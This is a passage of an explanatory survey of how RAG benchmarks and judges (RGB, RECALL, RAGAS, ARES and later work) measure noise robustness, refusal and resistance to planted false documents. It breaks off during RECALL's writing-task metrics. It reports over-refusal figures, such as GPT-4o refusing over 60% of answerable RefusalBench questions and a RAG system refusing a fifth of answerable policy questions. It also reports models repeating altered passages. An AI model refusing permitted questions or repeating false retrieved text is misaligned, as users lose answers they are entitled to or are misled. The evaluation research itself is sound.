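# What RGB, RECALL, RAGAS and ARES measure in retrieval-augmented generation, and what each leaves unmeasured

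## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what can be scored

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using retrieved documents as well as its training. A search component, the retriever, looks through a collection of documents and returns passages that seem relevant to the question. A language model, the generator, then writes an answer from the question and those passages. RAG is useful for facts that the training data could not have contained, such as yesterday's news or a company's internal files, and it gives the reader sources to check.

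Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They called a language model's weights its parametric memory, which stays fixed after training, and the searchable collection a non-parametric memory, which an operator can replace with a newer one. Their system correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The better of two 11-billion-parameter models that answered without documents (closed-book) reached 36.6%.

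One overall accuracy figure is enough for that comparison, but it is less useful for finding which part of a system caused a wrong answer. Between September and November 2023, four research groups released tools for more detailed evaluation: two datasets and two automated judges.

### One question from collection to answer

*RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a document can lead a model to a wrong answer. When the model in its example is asked who won the 2017–18 UEFA Champions League and has only the question, it correctly replies "Real Madrid CF". When it also has a search result that names FC Barcelona as the winner, it replies "FC Barcelona". A passage altered in this way to state something false is called a counterfactual document.

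Liu and colleagues give their passages directly to the model. In practice, such a passage could reach a model through a complete retrieval-augmented generation system.

The system first needs a collection of text to search. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which is recent enough to cover the final. They cut the articles into 21 million pieces of 100 words, called chunks, which the retriever searches. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, suggest chunks of about 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for question answering and 512 for summarising long documents, but add that there is no golden rule. Cutting can separate a sentence from the context it needs. In the Champions League example, the decisive sentence says only who "the winner of the tournament" was, so a chunk that begins there names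 the winner but not the season.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. When the question arrives, the system converts it too and looks for the nearest chunks. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, the weight that the retriever gives to a chunk $z$ for a question $x$ is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

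where $d$ and $q$ are the encoders for documents and for questions. The retriever keeps the top few chunks, five or ten in their training runs. Other retrievers match words instead of vectors, and many systems run both kinds and merge the rankings.

This calculation does not check whether a passage is true. A passage that names FC Barcelona as the winner differs from the original by one club name, so its vector probably lies about as close to the question as the original's. The retriever may also return a noise document, which is on the topic but does not contain the answer, such as a passage about the same season that gives the top scorer (Cristiano Ronaldo, with 15 goals) but not the winner.

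The passages that reach the generator along with the question form the context. Lewis and colleagues had their generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, consider each passage separately and then combined the results. In one of their two versions the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}K} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

This is the average probability that the generator writes $y$ after reading each retrieved passage, weighted by how highly the retriever rated that passage. Suppose the retriever gives the altered passage a weight of 0.6 and the original 0.4, and the generator has a 90% chance of naming the club in the passage it reads and a 10% chance of naming the other. Then "FC Barcelona" gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and "Real Madrid CF" gets 0.42. Either a retriever that preferred the original passage or a generator that kept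 to what it had learned in training would have corrected the answer, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which of the two to work on.

Most current systems skip the sum and paste all the passages into the prompt of an unmodified language model, so there are no separate weights to inspect. A growing number also let the model run the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines, where the designer fixes the steps beforehand, from agentic RAG, where the model chooses as it goes whether to search, for what, and how often. An agent might answer the Champions League question without searching, or it might read "FC Barcelona", treat that as doubtful, and search again. Response time then becomes something to measure as well. Tang and colleagues report that a question took a system called Adaptive-RAG 0.35 seconds with no retrieval,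 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several rounds.

### What a score can compare

After a run, a tester has the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The tester can compare two of these with each other, or one of them with a reference prepared beforehand.

A tester can compare the retrieved passages with gold evidence, meaning passages known to contain what the question needs. This tests only the retriever. If the collection holds both the original Champions League passage and the altered copy, and the retriever returns only the copy, the retriever fails. Context relevance is a looser check that needs no gold evidence. It measures only whether the passages bear on the question, so the altered copy would pass.

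The answer can be scored in three ways. Faithfulness is whether the context supports the claims in the answer, and answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. A false answer can meet both criteria. Correctness is whether the answer is true, which in practice usually means that it matches a reference answer, here "Real Madrid CF". Suppose the context consists of the altered passage alone, which introduces the competition's 63rd season and then names FC Barcelona as the winner. Four possible answers would score as follows.

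| Answer | Faithful to the context? | Relevant to the question? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FC Barcelona." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Real Madrid CF." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It was the 63rd season." | Yes | No | True, but does not match the reference answer |
| "Liverpool." | No | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, no answer that simply names a club can be both faithful and correct. A law firm that wants its assistant to report what the files say would prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues prefer the second, because they hope for correct answers whatever the passages contain, at least when the true fact was in the model's training data. An answer could also report the conflict ("the passage names FC Barcelona, but Real Madrid won"). That answer is correct, but a scorer who checked its claims one by one would find support in the passage only for the first half.

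Scoring correctness doesn't show whether an answer came from the retrieved documents. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right. Tang and colleagues point out that a good score has two explanations: either the model already had the knowledge, or its answer depended on the evidence. Comparing closed-book answers with answers from retrieved passages and answers from gold evidence helps separate the two, but a model that reads the gold evidence may still answer from memory. Changing the evidence is a more direct test. If someone changes the club in the passage to FC Barcelona and the answer changes with it, the answer depended on the passage.

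Faithfulness scores can also mislead, depending on how faithfulness is defined. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers that a model wrote with no context scored 0.978 for faithfulness, while every system that retrieved something scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The scoring software counted an answer as faithful if none of its claims contradicted the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context. The same answers would fail under the stricter definition, which requires the context to support each claim.

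### Reference answers and LLM judges

Correctness and retrieval accuracy are normally reference-based, meaning that scoring them requires a reference answer or gold evidence. Faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance can all be reference-free, because they compare only the question, the retrieved context and the generated answer.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores the output of another system, with or without a reference answer. If the reference is "Real Madrid CF", strict text matching would reject the answer "Real Madrid", but an LLM judge can accept it. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of generators, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference answer and returned 1 if the two agreed in meaning and 0 otherwise. The researchers considered this an easy task for a judge because it is a closed comparison of two short texts.

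The LiveRAG competition, held with the SIGIR information-retrieval conference in 2025, illustrates both uses. According to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), the organisers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score every submission for correctness against a reference answer and for faithfulness against the passages the system had retrieved, and both scores counted towards the result. Because of the budget, the judge saw only the first 300 words of an answer and, for faithfulness, only the first ten passages.

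Reference-free scoring is attractive because writing reference answers is slow, and for a company's private documents nobody may have written any. But it can miss errors that come from the retrieved passage. In the running case, with the altered passage as context, "FC Barcelona" should do well on all three reference-free scores because the passage bears on the question, the answer follows from the passage, and it names a winner as the question requires. Detecting the error requires a reference answer or a judge that uses outside knowledge.

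### Benchmarks for systems and benchmarks for judges

In this field, "benchmark" can mean two kinds of dataset. A benchmark for systems is a fixed set of questions, documents and reference answers used to compare RAG systems. A benchmark for judges is a set of outputs that people have labelled, used to compare automated judges.

The Champions League question could appear in a benchmark for systems or in one for judges. In a benchmark for systems, the entry would hold the question, the documents and the correct answer, "Real Madrid CF", and each system would produce its own answer. In a benchmark for judges, the entry might hold the question, the altered passage, the answer "FC Barcelona" and a person's verdict that this answer is faithful to the passage. A judge that marked the answer unfaithful, perhaps because its training data included the real result, would be scored as wrong. Knowledge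 that helps a generator on the first kind of benchmark can therefore hurt a judge on the second.

Published work still mostly keeps fixed datasets and automated judging separate. Tang and colleagues find that the most widely used tests are still short-answer questions over Wikipedia, which researchers can score by matching strings and compare with public baselines. Researchers report results from diagnostic tools that use model judges less often, partly because the scores are hard to compare with older results.

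The four tools, all from 2023, fall on both sides of this divide. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, RGB, in September. RGB is a dataset of questions drawn mostly from recent news, half in English and half in Chinese. It tests how generators handle noise documents, missing answers, answers spread over several documents, and false documents. In the same month, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAGAS, a set of prompts and calculations for scoring faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance without reference answers. The paper also introduced WikiEval, a small benchmark for judges built on 50 Wikipedia pages.

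Liu and colleagues followed in November with RECALL, a dataset about historical events and scientific terms that pairs true passages with altered ones. The model answers each question by choosing between two options. ARES (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), also from November, trains small language models to judge the same three qualities, using synthetic questions and answers generated from the user's own documents. It then uses human labels to correct for the judges' errors. The user must supply the documents, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more labelled cases.

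| Tool | Questions | Documents | Reference answers | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000, in English and Chinese | Search results, sorted by whether they contain the answer; some edited to be false | Supplied | Mostly exact matching, with ChatGPT as a second check on refusals and error reports |
| RECALL (Liu and colleagues) | Over 47,000 samples, including some writing tasks | Original and altered passages | Supplied, with a wrong option alongside | Accuracy on two options; word-overlap measures for written text |
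| RAGAS (Es and colleagues) | The user's own | The user's own | Not needed | Prompts to a general-purpose LLM judge, plus embeddings |
| ARES (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | The user's own, plus synthetic ones for training the judges | The user's own | Not needed for scoring | Trained LLM judges with a statistical correction from human labels |

In *MultiHop-RAG* (January 2024), Tang and Yang objected that RGB and RECALL mainly evaluate generation and do not specifically address retrieval accuracy. They also wrote that RAGAS and ARES use language models to assess RAG output automatically but introduce no benchmarking datasets. The strength of this second criticism depends on what kind of benchmark is meant.

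## Irrelevant documents: noise, refusal and combining sources in RGB

Chen and colleagues chose RGB's passages beforehand, so they could decide how many were useful, which a tester can't do with a live search engine. Choosing them beforehand also leaves the retriever untested, as Tang and Yang objected.

### How Chen and colleagues built RGB

ChatGPT drafted an event, a question and an answer from each news article, and articles that yielded no event were discarded. People then checked the answers and removed questions that would be hard to answer with a search engine.

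For each remaining question, Chen and colleagues used Google to fetch ten web pages and their snippets. They split the pages into chunks of up to 300 tokens and used a dense retriever (a search model that compares embeddings) to select the 30 chunks closest to the question. They then sorted these chunks and the snippets by whether they contained the answer, and used those without it as noise documents.

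RGB has 600 base questions, 200 that need facts from more than one document, and 200 that test what a model does with documents containing planted errors. Half of each set is in Chinese, so English scores are based on 300 questions for the base set and 100 for combining documents. Chen and colleagues used recent news so that models could not already know the answers, but this advantage fades as newer models train on later text.

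Some passages were sorted into the wrong group. In March 2024 the team added corrected files to its code repository, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The new files remove the misplaced passages, add some useful ones and correct some of the answers. Sorting mistakes matter most when the model is supposed to refuse. If a "noise" passage contains the answer in different words, a model that recognizes it and answers loses a point. The scores published in 2023 predate these corrections.

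### Three tests from one pool of passages

Every question comes with five documents. One base question is who won the most valuable player (MVP) award at the 2023 Super Bowl, the American football final. The answer is Patrick Mahomes.

Noise robustness is the ability to find the answer when some of the documents, called noise documents, lack it. The noise ratio is the share of noise documents among the five given to the model. At a ratio of 0.8, four documents might cover the previous year's game while one names Mahomes, and the model passes if its answer names him.

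Negative rejection is a model's ability to decline to answer when none of the documents contains the answer, which is a noise ratio of 1. A model passes only by refusing, and the prompt supplies a fixed refusal sentence that gives "insufficient information in documents" as the reason.

Information integration is the ability to assemble an answer from several documents. Chen and colleagues extended the Super Bowl question to cover both 2022 and 2023, so the model has to take Cooper Kupp from one passage and Mahomes from another. All tests in a given language use the same instructions, and the model must decide for itself whether to answer or refuse.

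The scoring looks for a string in the output. For $N$ questions,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i \text{ appears in } y_i\right] \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[s \text{ appears in } y_i\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the reference answer, $y_i$ is the model's output, $s$ is the refusal sentence, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy serves for both noise robustness and information integration. Since models don't always follow instructions to the letter, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT read the outputs and decide which ones amounted to a refusal.

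The noise test's results are hard to interpret because raising the noise ratio also removes useful passages. At a ratio of 0, all five passages contain the answer, and at 0.8 only one does. A model that was never distracted by noise, but overlooked the answer in any given passage 24% of the time, would score 76% with one useful passage. With five, it would score $1 - 0.24^5$, or about 99.9%, if its lapses were independent. Real lapses are probably not independent, but some of the fall in accuracy must come from having fewer chances to find the answer. A cleaner design keeps the useful passages and adds noise passages to them. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) does this by giving each question its gold documents plus three noise documents.

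### The scores of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with six or seven billion parameters. All six are now obsolete. These are their English scores, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, noise 0.8 | Refusals, exact match | Refusals, judged by ChatGPT | Combining, no noise | Combining, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 76.00 | 24.67 | 45.00 | 55 | 34 |
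| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67 | 70.67 | 9.00 | 25.00 | 45 | 35 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 57.33 | 10.33 | 41.33 | 34 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67 | 60.33 | 17.00 | 33.33 | 60 | 43 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 73.67 | 31.00 | 35.67 | 55 | 37 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33 | 64.67 | 5.67 | 32.33 | 40 | 24 |

ChatGPT's correct answers fell from 289 out of 300 to 228. It still got 270 right (90.00%) at a noise ratio of 0.6, with two useful passages left, so most of the loss came at the last increase in noise.

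Chen and colleagues read the wrong answers and found three causes. Sometimes the part of a passage that matches the question is far from the part that answers it. Asked whom Iga Świątek beat in the Qatar Open final, ChatGLM2 named Ons Jabeur, who appeared in a noise passage about a different tournament. The article with the correct answer, Anett Kontaveit, mentioned the Qatar Open only at the start and Kontaveit much later. In other cases the model repeated speculation from a passage. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, it gave a pre-launch rumour, "Apple Reality Pro", although another passage had the real name, Vision Pro. The model also confused related concepts. For example, when asked for Tesla's total revenue for a quarter ($18.76 billion), it gave the automotive revenue ($16.86 billion).

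ChatGPT used the prescribed refusal sentence in 24.67% of the English cases and 5.33% of the Chinese ones, but when it judged its own responses, it counted 45.00% and 43.33% as refusals. Most of the apparent difference between the languages was therefore in how ChatGPT worded its refusals. Even by the higher count, it answered more than half of the questions whose answers were not in its documents.

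Models did worst at combining documents. The best English score without noise was Vicuna's 60%, only five questions ahead of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues also sorted ChatGLM2's errors. In 28% of them, the model gave one answer to both halves of a question, such as placing France and Germany in the same World Cup group. In another 28% it ignored one half, and in 6% it attached an answer to the wrong half. The remaining 38% were the same kinds of error as in the noise test. Chen and colleagues suspect that the passages for one half of a question act as noise for the other half. That would fit their finding that accuracy fell significantly at a noise ratio of 0.4 on these questions, but only at 0.8 on simple ones.

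### A rerun in 2026

In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues reran RGB in March 2026, though only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With RGB's ordinary set-up, GPT-4o-mini lost no accuracy as noise increased. On the questions that need several documents, it scored 82% without noise and 80% at a noise ratio of 0.4. GPT-3.5 fell from 55% to 34%, but all its scores on that test exactly match ChatGPT's from 2023, so the team may have reused them.

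They also tested a system that first turns the five documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. This raised GPT-3.5's score on combining documents from 55% to 86.86%, so much of its earlier difficulty was probably in extracting facts from running text.

Refusal rates hardly changed, and every configuration refused less than half of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o-mini's best rate was 42.66%, with a prompt that confined it to the documents. With the graph software's default prompt, it refused 12.66%.

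Models also seem to be worse at combining facts when the questions are harder. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses documents with a gap where the key fact belongs and fills the gap with several different values in turn, so a model that answers from memory will get most of the versions wrong. On the English questions that need several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.32% and GPT-4.1 scored 69.41%. These questions are of three types. Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.00% when it had to join one fact about each of two things, which is roughly what RGB's two-part questions require. It scored 56.36% when it had to list every value of an attribute, and 54.53% when it had to build a general answer from facts about many related entities. *SKA-Bench* (2025) applies RGB's tests to tables and knowledge graphs, and sorts questions by whether they need two, three, four or more pieces of information.

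### What exact matching gets wrong

RGB marks an output as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. If the reference answer is "Patrick Mahomes", both "It was either Patrick Mahomes or Cooper Kupp" and the wrong answer "Cooper Kupp, not Patrick Mahomes" would pass. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, acknowledges the same weakness in its own scorer and gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". The study also tried an LLM judge, but the judge fell short of the accuracy threshold set in advance, and string matching remained the main measure.

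String matching can also mark a wrong answer to a two-part question as correct. "Mahomes in 2022 and Kupp in 2023" has both years wrong, but it would pass if the answer key lists the surnames, because both appear. Chen and colleagues found few cases where a model gave the answer to one half of a question for the other, but they read only answers already marked wrong, so they could have missed complete swaps that passed as correct.

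Correct answers can also be marked wrong, as "Real Madrid" would be if the reference answer were "Real Madrid CF". In RGB, "$18.8 billion" would fail against the reference answer "18.76 billion" for Tesla. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) gives two examples from other datasets. "Soccer" fails against "association football", and "Wizards and witches who have committed crimes" fails against "magical criminals" as a description of the prisoners in Azkaban.

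How often this happens depends on the questions and on how strict the matching is. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, found that exact match missed about 47% of the answers finally accepted. Correcting for this moved Claude Opus 4.7 from fifth place to third. RGB should miss fewer, because the reference answer only has to appear somewhere in the output, and its answers are mostly names, dates and figures. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists several common mismatches. One of them would not affect RGB: a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to basketball, where the reference is just "1995". Others would, such as answers that depend on when someone asks the question, or reference answers that are wrong.

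These errors don't cancel out when researchers compare models. Tan and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at picking out facts because they copied the source word for word, while larger models paraphrased. GPT-4 models tended to shorten a full date to the month and year. On the riddles the bias was reversed, and weaker models gained more from human review. A gap of a few points between two models on RGB may therefore come from phrasing.

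Researchers still use this kind of scoring. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* measures accuracy on four of its five datasets by checking whether the output contains the reference answer.

### Refusing too little and too much

A model that answered every prompt with the refusal sentence would score 100% on negative rejection and 0% on RGB's other tests. Less extreme trade-offs between refusing and answering are harder to see, because the accuracy score counts a refusal as a wrong answer. ChatGPT missed 72 of the 300 English questions at a noise ratio of 0.8, and some of those misses may have been refusals, which do less harm than false answers.

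RGB can also mark a correct answer as wrong. One of its unanswerable cases asks which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, with passages that don't mention the winner. A newer model may already know the reference answer, Norway, but it fails if it gives that answer. As in the Champions League example, whether it should fail depends on whether the operator wants answers from the documents alone.

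The prompt can almost completely determine whether a model refuses. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages with each question and told it to use only the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no documents and a different prompt. Tan and colleagues object to RGB's refusal instruction because a model that follows instructions more closely will refuse more often, so its score will partly measure how well it follows instructions.

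Newer benchmarks measure unnecessary refusals as well as failures to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or its documents to introduce one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle. Some alterations were slight enough that a good model should still answer. When a refusal was needed, the model had to refuse for the right reason.

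Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best with single documents, at 73.0%. With several documents, it dropped to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered, so counting only missed refusals would be misleading.

Of the defects that Muhamed and colleagues tested, models handled missing information best, and it is the only one that RGB's refusal test covers. This result may slightly overstate the models' ability, because they also used "missing information" as a catch-all label when something else was wrong. Nearly every model failed on questions at the wrong level of detail, such as a request for a city's average income when the documents give two people's salaries.

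Real company questions produced lower scores. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took queries from the logs of working systems and paired 227 test cases with passages that were on topic but insufficient to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 models, refused 42.7% of the time. The worst, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, refused 6.6% of the time. Adding explicit rules to the prompt for handling gaps improved refusals significantly in only two of the 13 models.

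These percentages can't be compared directly with RGB's because the questions, prompts and definitions of a correct refusal differ. But they consistently show that refusing correctly was still difficult for strong models from 2025.

To keep models from answering from memory, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, chose facts too new for both the documents and the models. They built their collection from the wiki for the video game Minecraft as of 31 March 2025 and took their unanswerable questions from pages that appeared later. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The answer is four points, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

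One model correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Another said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, so it gave zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old pages may still exist. A third model, given no documents, made up a value of eight. RGB's judge only had to decide whether an output counted as a refusal, so it might well have accepted a premise denial.

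A single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations across 27 models. Letting the model search again when it found its passages insufficient lowered the rate in 30, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% against 69.3%). Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. Similarly, in *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model with three billion parameters, trained specifically to abstain and explain why, matched or beat much larger models without such training.

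Extended reasoning has had mixed effects on refusal. It raised one Qwen3 model's refusals by 18.1 percentage points in tests by Miao and colleagues, but changed Claude Sonnet 4's result in RefusalBench by less than one point. In DeclineCraft, it significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of 13 models when they had no documents, mostly because they began denying the premise. With documents, the effect varied by model.

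A retriever can help a model abstain by signalling that it found nothing relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Qwen3-32B abstained on 21.4% of the Natural Questions cases that called for abstention when the search tool behaved normally, and on 99.6% when the tool gave its strongest refusal signal.

A system can also hedge instead of answering or refusing. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports and counted answers, refusals and hedges separately. A plain RAG system refused the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. A system with five cooperating agents often hedged on the unanswerable questions, with responses that noted the missing evidence and then offered related information. Only ten of the questions were unanswerable, so the finding about unnecessary refusals is firmer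 than the one about hedging.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) extends the test to multi-step searches. Each of its 889 questions becomes unanswerable at the start, middle or end of the search, because the answer is unknown, a premise is false or the question is underspecified.

### What counts as noise

RGB sorts passages only by whether they contain the answer, but real search results don't divide so neatly.

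Outdated passages can also mislead a model. In another of RGB's refusal cases, the question is who will direct the film *Irredeemable*. The reference answer is Jeymes Samuel, but a passage reported that Fox had attached the writer-director Adam McKay to the project, and the model named McKay. RGB counts such a passage as noise because it lacks the reference answer, but the rival answer makes it much harder to ignore than an article about the comic book. RGB puts both kinds of passage in the same pool and reports a single score for them.

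RGB also doesn't account for duplicates. Five passages that repeat one news agency's story count as five useful documents, although they amount to one source. Noise passages can also repeat each other. In the Apple case, the noise passages at higher ratios all contained predictions about the headset's name, so the model received the same wrong idea several times.

Sorting passages into relevant and irrelevant leaves no category for those that are partly relevant. Khoeurn and colleagues describe passages in policy reports that are on topic but give a figure for the wrong year or region. *ARMOR* (2026) examines the top three results from a standard retriever on three sets of multi-step questions, and adds a middle category, "inconsequential", for passages that relate to the question but aren't essential to it. It reports more noise when searching for a whole multi-step question than when searching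 for its simpler parts. *NOVA* (2026) divides relevant noise more finely, into passages about the right entity, passages about the right kind of relationship between the wrong entities, and passages on the general theme.

The kind of noise affects a model's score. Tan and colleagues kept the number of noise documents at five and changed only how closely they resembled the useful document. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.33% on their Chinese questions with five dissimilar documents, and 80.83% when they replaced four of these with more similar ones. The 72-billion-parameter version lost less than three percentage points. RGB's noise ratio would be the same in both conditions.

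Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared random documents with "hard negatives", misleading passages that a language model wrote for each question. On questions from Tang and Yang's dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% with no distractors, 81.0% with a random document and 33.0% with a hard negative. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with a random document, but only to 63.3% with a hard negative. RGB uses only on-topic noise, so it would miss that weakness. The hard negatives are synthetic, though, and may be more misleading than what a search engine usually returns.

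The number of documents also matters. Miao and colleagues report that working company systems often pass 10 to 20 documents to the generator, while RGB passes five. Lee and colleagues also gave their models tools, including a retriever, and let them plan in several steps. The tools improved scores when the input was clean and lowered them when it contained distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to errors that carry over between steps, as when a wrong idea from a distractor shapes the next search, which then brings in more irrelevant text.

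## False documents: counterfactual robustness in RGB and RECALL

A counterfactual document contains a wrong answer, whereas a noise document contains no answer. A model that reads a counterfactual document carefully will therefore repeat its error. RGB and RECALL both test whether models give the true answer anyway, an ability that Chen and colleagues, who built RGB, call counterfactual robustness.

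### RGB: a hundred questions in each language

For the counterfactual test, Chen and colleagues needed questions that the models could already answer, because a model can correct a false document only if it can give the right answer without it. The noise tests had used questions chosen to be ones the models could not already answer. They had ChatGPT write questions it could already answer, along with the answers. From a news question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in medicine, for example, it produced one about the 2021 literature prize, which Abdulrazak Gurnah won. People checked the answers, retrieved documents and replaced the true answer in them with a false one.

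RGB uses the same prompt as in its other tests, which includes a warning that the documents may contain errors. A model that finds a conflict with the facts should write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and then give the correct answer. RGB calculates the error detection rate in two ways, as the share of outputs that contain this sentence and as the share that ChatGPT judges to report an error. The error correction rate is the share of detected cases in which the model also gives the right answer.

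Most of the six models knew too few of the answers for the test to be meaningful, so Chen and colleagues report results only for those that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly without documents. These were ChatGPT in English and Chinese, and Qwen-7B-Chat in Chinese.

| Model and language | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with false documents | Errors detected, exact match | Errors detected, judged by ChatGPT | Errors corrected |
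|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 57.14 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 25.00 |

Each language has 100 questions, so one percentage point is one question. ChatGPT knew 89 of the English answers but gave 9 of them after reading the false documents. It reported an error in the documents seven or eight times.

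The correction rates rest on very few cases. ChatGPT's English rate of 57.14% is 4 out of 7, 33.33% is 1 out of 3, and 25.00% is 1 out of 4. Those denominators match the detections that ChatGPT counted, so the models reported and corrected an error six times across 300 trials. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 7 runs from about 18% to 90%. The drop from 89% to 9% is reliable, but there are too few cases to rank the three rows by how well they correct errors.

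In the Chinese row, ChatGPT gave the right answer 17 times but corrected a detected error only once. If all the figures describe the same 100 outputs, it gave about 16 right answers without reporting that the documents were wrong. RGB's detection rate does not count these answers.

The prompt may have lowered the models' scores. It also includes an instruction to refuse when the documents don't contain the correct answer, and documents that name the wrong laureate don't contain it. A model could reasonably reply with the refusal sentence, and that reply would fail on both accuracy and detection.

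### RECALL: edits to the answer and edits around it

RECALL has more than 47,000 samples. Liu and colleagues built them from EventKG, a knowledge graph of historical events, and a set of terms in computer science, mathematics and physics. ChatGPT turned each entry into a paragraph, wrote a question about it and made most of the counterfactual edits.

RECALL's question-answering part has two versions. In QA-A, the edit changes the answer itself, so "Real Madrid CF" becomes "FC Barcelona", or "novel" materials become "traditional" ones. In QA-NA, the edit changes something other than the answer, such as moving the Champions League season to 2018–19 or describing drug delivery as "withholding" compounds. A model that passes QA-NA still takes the right answer from a passage with an error elsewhere.

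In both versions the model chooses between the true answer and the false one that ChatGPT invented, with the original passage, the edited passage or no passage. These are the accuracies on QA-A, in per cent.

| Model | Events, true passage | Events, edited passage | Events, no passage | Science, true passage | Science, edited passage | Science, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 6B | 94.50 | 15.71 | 61.41 | 87.96 | 36.05 | 66.49 |
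| Llama 2 13B | 96.59 | 12.80 | 62.21 | 93.39 | 27.52 | 75.36 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.94 | 13.00 | 59.32 | 87.57 | 33.43 | 69.43 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 90.18 | 15.15 | 62.89 | 81.30 | 36.57 | 64.72 |

On RECALL's event questions, Llama 2 scored far lower with a false passage (12.80%) than with no passage (62.21%). On QA-NA, where the edits leave the answer intact, its score fell only from 97.20% with true passages to 94.29% with edited ones.

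All four models resisted the science edits better than the event edits. Liu and colleagues suggest that swapping a name or date leaves an event passage coherent, whereas the science edits often contradict the rest of the paragraph. The models also already knew more of the science answers, which could explain part of the gap.

To isolate the harm done by a false passage, Liu and colleagues define the Misleading Rate. It is the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the edited passage, out of those it gets right with no passage:

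$$\text{Misleading Rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p_i^{e} \neq a_i \,\wedge\, p_i^{n} = a_i\right]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p_i^{n} = a_i\right]}$$

Here $p_i^{e}$ is the model's choice with the edited passage, $p_i^{n}$ is its choice with no passage, and $a_i$ is the correct answer. On the event questions, Llama 2's rate was 84.92% when the edit changed the answer and 3.60% when the edit changed something else.

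The other part of RECALL is a writing task. The model turns an event's record into a paragraph, or condenses a description of a scientific term into a one-sentence definition. Measures of word overlap barely register the edits, because only a few words differ. Llama 2's BLEU score on events fell only from 19.05 to 18.31. Liu and colleagues therefore count how often the planted errors come back, in the Mistake Reappearance Rate:

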